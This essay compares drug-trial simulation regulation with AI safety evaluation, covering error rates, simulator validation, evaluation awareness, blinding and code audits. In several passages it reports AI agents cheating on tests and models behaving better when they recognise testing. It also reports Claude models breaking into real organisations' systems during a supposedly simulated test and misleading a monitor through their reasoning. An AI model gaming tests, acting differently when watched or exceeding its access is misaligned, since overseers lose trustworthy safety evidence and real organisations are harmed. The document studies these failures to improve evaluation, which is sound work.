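The developer should decide before testing how to count runs in which the agent cheated. If the claim is that the agent does its work properly, the natural rule is to count them as failures. If testers find a flaw, they should fix it and rerun the whole test, because other agents may have used it unnoticed. They should also start each run with an empty record, because a flaw in one test can affect the results of tests that don't contain it. In one of Vaid's experiments, 70% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that saw an empty record.

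Training a model not to exploit the flaws that testers have found may teach it to avoid those particular flaws while it continues to exploit others.

### When it pays to submit a bad product

Tetenov (2016), in *An Economic Theory of Statistical Testing*, connects the error rate of a test with the kind of product that companies submit to it. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) developed the idea further in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*. Suppose a company knows that its product is worthless, and that testing costs $C$, approval would bring a profit of $V$ before that cost, and the test approves worthless products with probability $\alpha$. The company loses money on average by submitting the product if

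$$\alpha V - C < 0, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad \alpha < \frac{C}{V}.$$

A low enough error rate therefore protects the public both by stopping most of the worthless products that companies submit and by discouraging companies from submitting them. Yang and colleagues give this as one reason regulators insist on controlling the worst-case Type I error rate.

The next table uses illustrative figures. The AI evaluation requires about 3,000 runs without a failure, at $5 each. A system that fails in 0.1% of uses has a 5% chance of passing.

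| | Drug trial | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $50 million | $15,000 |
| Profit from approval | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Error rate needed to deter a bad product | below 5% | below 0.015% |
| Actual error rate | 2.5% | 5% |
| Average result of submitting a bad product | loss of $25 million | gain of about $5 million |

The 2.5% limit works partly because drug trials are expensive, but the expense won't always deter a sponsor from testing a bad drug. If approval were worth $10 billion, a sponsor would gain $200 million on average by testing a useless drug. Requiring success in two independent trials would restore the deterrent. The drug would pass both only about one time in 1,600, so the average profit from approval would be about $6 million, far less than the cost of even the first trial.

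The AI evaluation in the table provides no deterrent, and its low cost also makes it easy to try again. If each slightly altered version of an unsafe system has an independent 5% chance of passing, the developer will need 20 attempts on average, at a total cost of $300,000, to gain $100 million.

Unlimited attempts can make the evaluation worthless to the public. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are unsafe, and the evaluation clears 5% of unsafe systems and 74% of safe ones. With one attempt each, it clears 5 unsafe systems and 666 safe ones, so 0.7% of the cleared systems are unsafe. If every developer keeps trying until it passes, all 1,000 systems are eventually cleared and 10% of them are unsafe, the same share as before testing.

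The argument assumes that the company knows its product is bad and cares only about money. Many AI developers would probably not release a system they knew to be dangerous, and a developer that did might face lawsuits and lose customers. These losses reduce $V$ and strengthen the deterrent. But no deterrent works on a developer who believes that an unsafe system is safe, so the error rate still has to be low enough to protect the public by itself.

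One response is to require about 7,850 clean runs instead of 3,000, so that submitting the unsafe system is no longer worthwhile. The runs would cost only about $39,000, but more of the safe systems would fail the test. A system that fails in 0.01% of uses, a tenth of the limit, would pass 46% of the time instead of 74%. And a system that passes because it was trained on the test or because the grader is flawed will probably pass the longer test too.

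It may be better to make failure expensive. In the table's example, if a developer had to forfeit about $5.3 million each time a system failed, submitting the unsafe system would no longer be profitable. A developer with a safe system that passes 74% of the time would forfeit an average of about $1.4 million on a single attempt, which is small compared with its expected profit. A mandatory delay before retesting would work similarly, since a late release costs money. Either rule requires someone outside the company to record every attempt, because a developer could otherwise test in private and submit only a version that passed.

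Repeating a simulation study costs a sponsor almost nothing, so almost no error-rate threshold would deter it from trying more seeds or scenarios. Regulators therefore have to control the final run themselves, by choosing its seed and some of its scenarios after the sponsor has frozen the design.

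## Whether behaviour in simulation predicts behaviour in use

A developer can choose fair scenarios, run enough repetitions and report every result, and still be wrong about how a system will behave after release. The simulator may differ from the real world in a way that matters, a risk shared by drug sponsors who simulate trials. Unlike a simulated patient, an AI system may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

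### How engineering regulators judge a simulator

Makers of medical devices use computer models to predict, for example, how a stent will bend or how a knee implant will wear. In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for deciding how far to trust such a model. The letters stand for verification and validation. The process that *In silico trials* describes comes down to six steps:

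1. State the question. It has to concern the real device rather than the model, and Pathmanathan (2024), in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, advises FDA applicants that asking whether a device is safe is too broad.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the part the model will play in answering the question.
3. Assess the model risk. As *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* explains, this depends on how heavily the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do.
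4. Set goals for credibility that match the risk. The standard lists 23 factors, and the manufacturer chooses a level of rigour for each.
5. Verify the model, which means checking that the program does its calculations correctly, for instance on problems with known solutions.
6. Validate the model by comparing its output with real measurements, and judge whether those measurements are relevant to the context of use.

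For the two-look trial, verification would mean comparing the simulated error rate with the one from the formula, and validation would mean comparing the assumed recovery rate with hospital records. A program can easily match the formula while using a recovery rate that doesn't match the records.

A model that passes validation is credible only for a stated use. *Experimental and computational evaluation of knee implant wear and creep* rates its model as credible for low- to medium-risk applications, and only in one of its operating modes.

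FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) gives device makers a framework of this kind. It covers models built on physics or known mechanisms, so it doesn't cover a language model that simulates a bank customer. But separate FDA guidance on AI models that inform decisions about drugs starts with the same three steps (question, context of use and model risk), and none of them requires the model to consist of equations.

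The later steps transfer less easily. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* points out that V&V 40 assumes the simulation will be compared with a single set of real measurements, and that its wording suits laboratory bench tests. A simulated person, however, has to match real people in many respects at once.

Vehicle regulators have similar requirements. UN News reports that the UN rules of June 2026 require manufacturers to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. An amendment listed on GlobalAutoRegs that month would require them to document each simulation tool's scope and identify its limitations. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, adds that authorities would judge whether the simulation is suitable and could require demonstrations,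 audits or more tests. The rules also call for track and road tests, so a manufacturer can test the same pedestrian crossing in software and on a track, and compare where the car stops.

### A forecast checked after release

OpenAI's study of past ChatGPT conversations is a rare AI counterpart to this kind of validation. Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and fixed the forecasts before looking at the results. After release, they applied the same automated graders to real conversations. They also made retrospective forecasts for two earlier models. Across the 60 pairs of model and misbehaviour, the forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

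That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are about 100 times as common as others, and any method that identifies the common ones will produce a high correlation. A harder test is to compare the simulation with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. The simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but no more accurate overall.

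The simulation did better in categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, giving the better estimate in 8 of the 11. Across all the releases, it predicted the direction of such changes correctly 84% of the time. This is useful to a developer who wants to know what a new model has made worse, but nobody knows before release which categories will change.

The largest forecast error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A safety case that relied on the forecast and set a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have wrongly cleared the model.

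Williams and colleagues traced such errors to the simulated environment by having GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again in the simulator. The model and users were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rates had to come from the environment. Without that difference, the largest forecast error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, an ordinary engineering fault that they have since corrected. Measuring its effect required a comparison with real use.

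The validation covers only one context of use. The study excluded business customers' conversations and any conversation with an attached file, and it forecast fairly ordinary misbehaviour rather than catastrophes.

Outside evaluators have no access to private conversations, but they can get some of the same benefit from public ones. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, present public data as a way for governments and independent researchers to run realistic tests.

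### Simulated customers and simulated tools

The same steps would apply if a bank wanted to know whether its customer service agent will give account details to someone other than the account holder. If most of the evidence comes from conversations with simulated customers, the model risk is high, because the decision relies heavily on those conversations and a leak would do serious harm. The bank then needs to know how closely the simulated customers resemble real ones.

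In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people. The people played airline and shop customers in 165 tasks, dealing with the same AI agent as the simulated users. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users were too helpful, tending to give all the details at once and rarely complaining. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of the participants' messages.

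An error of this size can reverse a decision. Suppose a gate allows 30 failures in 100 conversations. The agent would pass about 97% of the time with the most lenient simulated user, but about 11% of the time with people.

Simulated and real success rates can also be close on average but differ on individual tasks. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks on which an agent's success rate with simulated users averaged 50%. With participants in the United States, it averaged 45.2%. But on the tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time. Part of the first gap is probably chance, since an agent that can do a task one time in five will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time. The second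 gap is less likely to be explained by chance in the choice of tasks.

The agent also served some groups worse than others, succeeding on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Testing with one simulated customer can't reveal such a difference. With the agent unchanged, the success rate on the full set of shopping tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model simulated the customer, so the simulator is another nuisance parameter.

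Both studies measured whether the agent finished its work, not whether it did harm. Their participants also acted out written instructions, and people with their own money at stake may behave differently.

Making simulated users more realistic is hard. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions based on their findings. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. They recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones.

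An agent's tools are difficult to simulate because the result of a command depends on files and servers outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model invent the result of each command. They gave it the record of the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past results and read-only access to network services.

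The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to say which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the second model had no help, and 49.5% when it had all the available help, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When a model repeated its own sessions in this simulator, its rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones. This similarity is more important for a safety case than GPT-5.4's failure to tell the continuations apart, because a convincing simulation could still produce the wrong failure rate.

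Failure rates from a mock company, such as the one in Khurdi's study, need a comparison like this before they can be used to estimate a real company's. Coding is probably the easiest work to check, since it leaves a complete record of the code and commands.

### How well models recognise tests

Researchers usually call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) reports the first systematic measurement of it. Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 records of conversations and agent runs from 61 sources, and asked nine leading models whether each record came from a test or real use.

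*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models distinguish tests from real use. It reports AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher "test" score to a randomly chosen test than to a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best model reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent runs.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and tests. The 12 models they tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. They also found two faults in the usual method. A set of questions that works well on one model can underestimate another's ability by up to 0.08. Every model also judged records written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be more like real use than records written by other models, so the choice of real examples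 can change the ranking.

These scores partly reflect the choice of material. About three-quarters of the tests were chats, many of them short exam-style questions, while 44% of the real examples were agent sessions, mostly coding. An exam question is easy to distinguish from a coding session, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a model would recognise a carefully written safety test as a test.

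Asking a model directly also measures what it can recognise rather than what it notices unprompted. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound, on the untested assumption that the model answers honestly.

Williams and colleagues compared three measures on GPT-5.2. For the first, separate copies of the model classified each record. For the other two, monitors searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how others oversee or grade it.

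| Material | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Past conversations with a new reply | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Remarks about being tested in a model's reasoning give a lower bound on how often it recognises a test, because it can do so without writing that down. Researchers with access to the model's internals can also look there for a distinction between tests and real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical classifier, trained on internal activity, separated test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the information is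 present in the models, but not that it affects their behaviour.

### How much recognition changes behaviour

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real uses but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share $r$ of the tests, then

$$\text{recorded failure rate} = (1 - r) \times 5\%.$$

If this model recognised no tests, it would almost never pass a gate that requires 299 clean runs. If it recognised 90% of tests, it would pass 22% of the time, and if it recognised 99%, it would pass 86% of the time. The developer could compensate for 99% recognition with 100 times as many runs, but would need to know the recognition rate to choose that number.

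OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests, but few measurements of the effect's size exist. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, summarises an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal activity associated with being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of runs in which the model remarked on being tested fell from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, depending on the method. Misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Some of that rise may be a side effect, because suppressing internal activity can impair a model in other ways. Even so, a developer who saw only the original 0% would have been too confident.

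The same page describes training that reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% of runs to 0.4%, while remarks about being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. If o3 made such a remark whenever it recognised a test, the increase would be far too small to explain the drop in covert actions. But unspoken recognition could have risen by more, so it remains unclear how much of the drop came from o3 recognising tests.

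The most effective way so far to keep models from recognising a simulation as a test is to start from real conversations. GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as it did live ones. Williams and colleagues found that its judgements relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py, which developers can remove. Faulty simulated tools may be another sign. In an online discussion of this work, one commenter said that tool errors prompt models to mention being tested.

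Recognition doesn't always make a model behave better. A model that believes nothing is real may also take risks that it would otherwise avoid.

### Real systems under a "simulated" label

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) added a fourth incident and examined the first three in depth.

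In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a piece of secret information. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but because of a configuration error, the model could reach the internet.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most people install Python software, to get its target to install it. Fifteen real systems installed the package before PyPI removed it. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

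Anthropic at first attributed the incidents to an honest mistake because the models' reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. It later concluded that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly judged the evidence to come from real systems in only about 1% of its actions.

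The researchers also edited the record and restarted the model just before it committed to its plan. When they added more signs that the system was real, the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without those signs. A plain statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the upload, although in 22% of those runs the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

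Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it had identified as real. The company had almost the same name as the fictional target, and the model treated the company as having agreed to take part. Adding a record of the company's years in business made no real difference; the model continued to engage with the company's site in 67% of those reruns, compared with 69% of the unedited ones. A banner forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

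Seven runs are too few to estimate how often such things happen, but they do affect how to interpret tests that carry a "simulated" label. A developer might discount misbehaviour in such a test because the model had good reason to think that nobody could get hurt. The trouble is that the model may apply the same reasoning to something real. For a given kind of task,

$$P(\text{harm in use}) = m\,h_s + (1-m)\,h_r,$$

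where $m$ is the share of real cases that the model takes for simulated ones, $h_s$ is the rate of harm when it believes the setting is simulated, and $h_r$ is the rate when it believes the setting is real. If $h_s$ is 30%, $h_r$ is zero and $m$ is one in 1,000, the model will do harm in 3 of every 10,000 tasks. Opus 4.7 is a warning against assuming that $h_r$ is zero.

A labelled simulation gives information about $h_s$ but very little about $m$, because a model that believes it is in a simulation is correct there. Anthropic ran into this limit when it recreated the conditions of the incidents in a simulator and had an automated auditor try to provoke misbehaviour. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. This might mean that they would stop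 if the systems were real, but Mythos 5 had also said its environment was simulated while it was attacking real systems.

A model's stated beliefs can also mislead graders. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as unreal. When the researchers gave the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. Testers should therefore score the actions in such runs separately from the model's explanation.

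Neither using a clear label nor removing it solves the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model also took unauthorised actions.

### What an equivalent of blinding needs

In a blinded drug trial, patients don't know whether they are receiving the drug or a placebo, and usually their doctors don't either. Hopes and expectations then affect both arms equally. Investigators can check the blinding by asking patients to guess. If the arms are the same size and far more than half of the guesses are right, something has revealed to patients which treatment they are receiving.

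Patients know they are in a trial and may look after themselves better because of it. This biases the result little, because it happens in both arms and the trial compares them. An AI release gate usually has no second arm and measures an absolute failure rate, so anything that improves behaviour only during tests makes the system look safer than it is. Comparing two models doesn't remove the problem if one of them recognises tests more often.

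A drug trial only has to withhold information from people, because a drug behaves the same way whether or not anyone is studying it. An AI system may behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested, so the test has to withhold that information from the system itself.

Just as clinical trials can check blinding by asking patients to guess which treatment they received, developers can mix test material with real use and ask the model to tell them apart. An AUROC near 0.5, no better than chance, would suggest that the blinding works. Li and colleagues want developers to report this score beside every safety result. Developers need to repeat the check for each new model, since newer models recognise tests more often. They should also examine the model's internal activity where they can, in case its answers aren't honest.

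Replayed conversations come close to this standard for everyday use, but tests of dangerous situations are harder to disguise. If real users almost never give an agent unsupervised access to a stranger's passwords, a test that does so will look suspicious however well the developer writes it.

In some situations, it may be more practical to measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour than to prevent the recognition. The developer can give the model the same task with signs of a test, signs of real use or neither, chosen at random for each run. If the failure rate stays the same, recognition matters less. If it changes, the safety case should use the highest of the three rates. Anthropic's edited records work this way, although they begin partway through a run, after the model has started to misbehave.

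The test also has to be safe if the blinding succeeds, because a model that believes its targets are real may attack them. Telling the model that there is no internet does not isolate the test from it, and Anthropic thinks that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

After release, the developer can compare the forecast with the model's behaviour in use. This is the only one of these checks that doesn't depend on fooling the model. Williams and colleagues argue that safety evaluations should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". The comparison comes too late to prevent harm from that model, so it is most useful for deciding how much to trust the next forecast.

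Better blinding can make a model more likely to mistake real use for a test, because realistic tests give it more reason to doubt that anything is real. This helps if the model behaves well only when it suspects that someone is watching, but it is dangerous if the model treats a suspected simulation as permission to misbehave. Anthropic suspects that training may already have pushed its models in this direction, because so many training tasks are simulations. A release gate can allow for this by counting a severely harmful action as a failure whether or not the model said that it was only a simulation.

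## How reviewers audit simulation reports and code

A simulation with fair scenarios and plenty of repetitions can still give a wrong error rate if the program contains a mistake. Reviewers can rarely detect the mistake from the error rate alone, so a regulator who wants to rely on that rate has to check the program, which requires a good deal of material from the sponsor.

### What the sponsor hands over

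In its draft, ICH asks for a simulation report with eleven items:

1. the questions that the simulation should answer
2. the trial designs and analyses that the sponsor compared
3. the operating characteristics, and why the sponsor chose them
4. the existing knowledge behind the scenarios
5. the scenarios themselves, with a clinical argument that they cover the plausible range
6. the data-generating model and the number of repetitions, with reasons for both
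7. the software and, if the sponsor wrote its own, the code
8. a summary of the results and conclusions
9. a few single simulated trials, described one by one
10. anything that limits the interpretation, such as uncertain assumptions
11. a clinical discussion of how far the results answer the original questions

The code should come with comments and instructions, such as a starting seed and a sample command that runs the program. The list in FDA's 2019 guidance is shorter and leaves out the questions, the limitations and the clinical discussion. It goes into more detail about code, because FDA's reviewers "will need to verify" the simulations. FDA asks for readable code, preferably in a widely used statistical language. If the sponsor needed a faster language, FDA suggests adding a version that its reviewers can run.

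EMA's *Overview of comments received* (2026) includes a request from EFPIA, the European drug industry association, to explain the clinical discussion in ICH's list or drop it, because it was unclear what doctors could say about simulation results. But doctors are the people who can judge whether a placebo death rate below 75% is plausible, so dropping their part would weaken the case for the scenarios. c4c, a European network for children's trials, wanted the list to require all eleven items and version-controlled code, meaning code with a record of every change.

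Statisticians also have checklists for planning a simulation. The best known, ADEMP, comes from a 2019 tutorial by Morris, White and Crowther and stands for aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands (the quantities a study tries to estimate), methods and performance measures. Lee, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Trial Simulation*, object that the tutorial has little on trials more complex than two arms side by side. Their framework, OCTAVE, covers objectives, characteristics of underlying factors, trial designs, analysis methods, valuation (how to judge the designs) and evidence (reporting and reproducibility).

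OCTAVE's most useful change for reviewers is to split the data-generating mechanism into underlying factors, which investigators can't change, such as how much patients vary, and the trial design, which they choose. A sponsor can simply promise nine interim looks, but has to justify assuming a 25% recovery rate. Some quantities don't fit neatly into either category. Lee and colleagues count enrolment speed as an underlying factor, although a sponsor could presumably raise it by adding hospitals. In an AI test, the mix of users would be an underlying factor, and the effort testers put into elicitation would be part of the design.

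### A mistake that makes a bad design look good

Take the two-look trial again, with the ordinary 2.5% threshold at both looks. About 4.2% of useless drugs pass it. Suppose the sponsor's program generates all the patients' results at the start of each repetition, which is a normal way to do it. At the halfway look, the program should select the first half of the patients, but because of a typing mistake it uses everyone. $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are then the same number, so no trial can fail at halfway and pass at the end:

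$$P(Z_1 > 1.96) + P(Z_1 \le 1.96 \text{ and } Z_2 > 1.96) = 0.025 + 0.$$

The program reports an error rate of 2.5%, exactly at the limit, and makes the trial look faster than it is. The effective drug in the table has an effect that a trial of the same size, with a single test at the end, would have 80% power to detect.

| | Correct program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| Useless drugs that pass | 4.2% | 2.5% |
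| Trials of the effective drug that stop halfway | 51% | 80% |
| Average enrolment with the effective drug, as a share of the maximum | 75% | 60% |

A subtler mistake is possible when results take time to arrive. Suppose a trial of 1,000 patients has its halfway look when the 500th patient enrols, and each result takes 90 days. If 100 of the 500 patients are still waiting for their results, the real analysis will use 400. A program that selects patients by enrolment date will use all 500, including the 100 results that are not yet available. With Pocock's stricter threshold for two looks, this program gives an error rate of 2.5%, but the true rate is about 2.6%, or about 2.7% if half of the enrolled patients are still waiting.

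Some trials deliberately use early measurements from patients who haven't finished follow-up, as the Goldilocks design did with six-week scores. ICH warns that this can raise the Type I error rate even without a programming mistake, unless the analysis accounts for it.

### The order of checks

Running the sponsor's program with the sponsor's seed is the easiest check and a sensible first one. The output should match the report exactly. If it doesn't, the sponsor may have copied a figure wrongly, changed the design after running the simulation, or left out a file. But both faulty programs would pass this check, because rerunning them would reproduce the same error. *Replicability of simulation studies for the investigation of statistical methods* (Luijken, Lohmann and colleagues, 2024) calls this reproduction and describes it as a bare minimum that adds no further evidence for the result.

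The reviewer then reruns the simulation with a new seed, to catch a sponsor who tried several seeds and reported the best result, which Luijken and colleagues call "seed hacking". The rerun needs more repetitions than the original, so that a design slightly over the limit is unlikely to pass by luck again. A new seed won't reveal faulty code, because the code is wrong whatever the seed.

To test the code, the reviewer can simplify the trial until the correct error rate is known from theory. It should be 2.5% with the halfway look switched off and 4.2% with it on. The program that used everyone's results would pass the first test and fail the second. The program that ignored the 90-day delay would pass both if the test assumed instant results. Lee and colleagues also recommend testing extreme cases, and one of them, very fast enrolment, would reveal this error. If all 1,000 patients enrol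 within 90 days, there are no results at the halfway look, so a correct program can't stop the trial early, but the faulty one still would.

Published formulas need this kind of check too. Lee and colleagues' tutorial gives the wrong formula for the Monte Carlo error of an average, such as the average number of patients. The formula uses the standard deviation across simulated trials without dividing it by the square root of the number of repetitions. If trial size has a standard deviation of 200 patients across 10,000 repetitions, the standard error of the average size is 2 patients, but the printed formula gives 200.

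Known answers exist only for simple versions of a trial, so a reviewer should also follow a few complete simulated trials. ICH wants examples with different adaptations and conclusions. A sponsor whose program used everyone's results could not supply a trial that missed its threshold at halfway and then succeeded, because the program never produces one. To find the other mistake, the reviewer must check the data the program used at the interim analysis, where a patient who enrolled the day before should not have a 90-day result.

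EFPIA asked how a sponsor should pick a "representative" run from so many. It may be better for the reviewer to choose a few runs by naming repetition numbers after the sponsor submits the report. Even so, a handful of runs will probably miss a fault that appears in one trial in 1,000.

The simulation also has to use the same rule as the real trial. Pocock's level of 2.94% per test is two-sided, so it allows 1.47% in each direction. Suppose the protocol lists the 2.94% but omits that it is two-sided. The simulation programmer reads it correctly and gets an error rate of 2.5%. The programmer of the trial's analysis applies the full 2.94% in the direction of success, so the real trial will pass about 4.8% of useless drugs. The simulation program contains no mistake, so a reviewer can find the problem only by comparing that program with the protocol and the analysis program.

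The FDA wants sponsors to specify the analysis software in advance and to submit enough detail about custom software to make the procedure unambiguous. After the trial, ICH expects the sponsor to report when the interim analyses took place and whether the committee followed the planned rule. A reviewer can confirm that the code matches the protocol without knowing whether the protocol's rule is good.

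The most thorough way to check the code is to have someone else reimplement the core of the simulation from the description. Lee and colleagues recommend that a second person on the sponsor's team do this before the full run. The second programmer shouldn't copy the original code, since the copy will contain the same mistakes.

The two programs should then process the same simulated patients. If they disagree about 10 trials in 10,000, their error rates will differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for Monte Carlo error. Comparing their decisions trial by trial reveals all ten. This check can still miss errors if both programmers misread a vague protocol in the same way, or if the description they share contains a wrong assumption.

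Once the program works, the reviewer can use it to run scenarios that the sponsor left out. FDA's reviewers asked sponsors to run such scenarios in some of the pilot's case studies. In one of its comments, EFPIA warns that sponsors can too easily call a scenario implausible when they dislike its result, which supports choosing scenarios broadly. But extra scenarios from the same program all rely on the same kind of data-generating model. If the model treats patients as independent but real patients infect one another, none of the scenarios will show the effect of those infections.

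### How often other people can repeat a simulation

Lohmann, Astivia and colleagues (2022), in *It's time! Ten reasons to start replicating simulation studies*, note that one simulation study can influence how researchers analyse thousands of later studies. A well-known example is the rule that a logistic regression, a common method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, needs at least ten cases of the outcome for each variable. This came largely from a simulation study by Peduzzi and colleagues, cited more than 7,900 times, but van Smeden and colleagues could not replicate the rule.

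In the RepliSims project, Luijken and colleagues tried to rebuild eight simulation studies from their published descriptions. Each study had at least 1,650 citations, and none came with open code or data. Teams of at least two people, all with formal training in quantitative methods, wrote new programs. They reproduced the results of one study almost perfectly. That study examined how to choose variables for a common method of adjusting for differences between patient groups. Some publications, however, gave too little information to program any of their simulations.

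A small omission can stop a replication. Flora and Curran tested methods for analysing answers on a scale, such as 1 to 5, but didn't report the cut-off points they used to turn continuous scores into the five categories. The cut-offs in a source they cited gave results that didn't match the article, and the replication team needed a correction from a later paper. The technical appendix should have contained example code, but its web links no longer worked.

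Eight studies that the teams chose themselves can't give a reliable failure rate, and these were academic papers rather than submissions to a regulator. But the project does show that experts can accept and cite a description for years even though it is too vague to program from, which is a good reason for regulators to ask for code. The description must still be detailed enough for someone to write the program again from it, because a reviewer with only the original code can't tell an intended rule from a mistake.

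### The burden on both sides

FDA's 2010 draft guidance called the use of simulation to show control of Type I error "controversial and not fully understood". In the 2013 slides *(A) Regulatory Perspective on Adaptive Design in the Confirmatory Phase*, Scott, a statistician at the FDA centre that reviews vaccines and other biological products, gives personal views on the subject. The centre had accepted such simulations in some cases, but Scott lists limited staff time, limited expertise, and the lack of standard methods and software among the difficulties. Scott advises sponsors to provide code and to consider making at least a "toy version" that FDA can run.

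By 2019, FDA had a clearer procedure, but reviewing a complex adaptive design still usually required extensive simulation and discussion between several offices, according to its guidance. Sponsors can request a formal agreement on a trial's design, and FDA aims to respond within 45 days. For complex designs, it recommends making the request only after long discussions, because reviewers may not finish in time. FDA doesn't seem to have published how often its reviewers find coding mistakes, so it is hard to say how much these reviews achieve.

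Industry's complaints about the burden are partly convincing. EFPIA says that choosing among equally complex designs often takes months, and that a full account of the rejected designs would be burdensome to write and review. A reviewer checking the chosen design's error rate probably doesn't need that account, provided the report includes a simpler benchmark. EFPIA also doubts that 100,000 repetitions are feasible for some Bayesian analyses, but FDA already accepts fewer when the result is clearly below the limit.

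### Auditing an AI evaluation

To audit an AI evaluation, a reviewer needs the harness, which is the software that gives the model its tasks, carries out its commands and records what happens. The reviewer also needs the prompts, the grader and its instructions, the exact model version, the sampling settings and the transcripts. Sampling settings control how much the model's answers vary, and they can matter a great deal, as they did for the harmful requests that Angell and colleagues tested.

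Rerunning the evaluation is harder than rerunning a drug simulation. The model may be available only through the developer's servers, and the developer can change or retire it. Even the same version may answer the same prompt differently each time. Saved transcripts partly solve this problem because a reviewer can grade them again without access to the model, but they don't show what the model would do with a different prompt.

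It is easier to test the harness on cases where the right answer is known. A reviewer can replace the model with a short script that always fails, always refuses or always crashes, and check what the harness records. Suppose an automated grader replies SAFE or UNSAFE, and the program counts a pass whenever the reply contains the letters "SAFE". Both replies do, so a model that failed all of 1,000 tests would get a perfect score. Rerunning the program would reproduce that score, but a single planted failure would reveal the mistake. Similarly, a script that tried to open an outside web page would have exposed the configuration error that connected Anthropic's cybersecurity tests to the internet.

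Faults in real tests have changed results by large amounts:

| Test | Fault | Effect | How to expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.4 | The simulator probably generated replies differently from the live service | Forecast of 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, against 35.2 in use | Run the released model in the simulator on its own users' conversations |
| Kouremetis's cybersecurity tasks | Models could find answers online or in the test's own files | 41.5% of tasks passed, but only 26.1% solved without cheating | Read how each run reached its answer |
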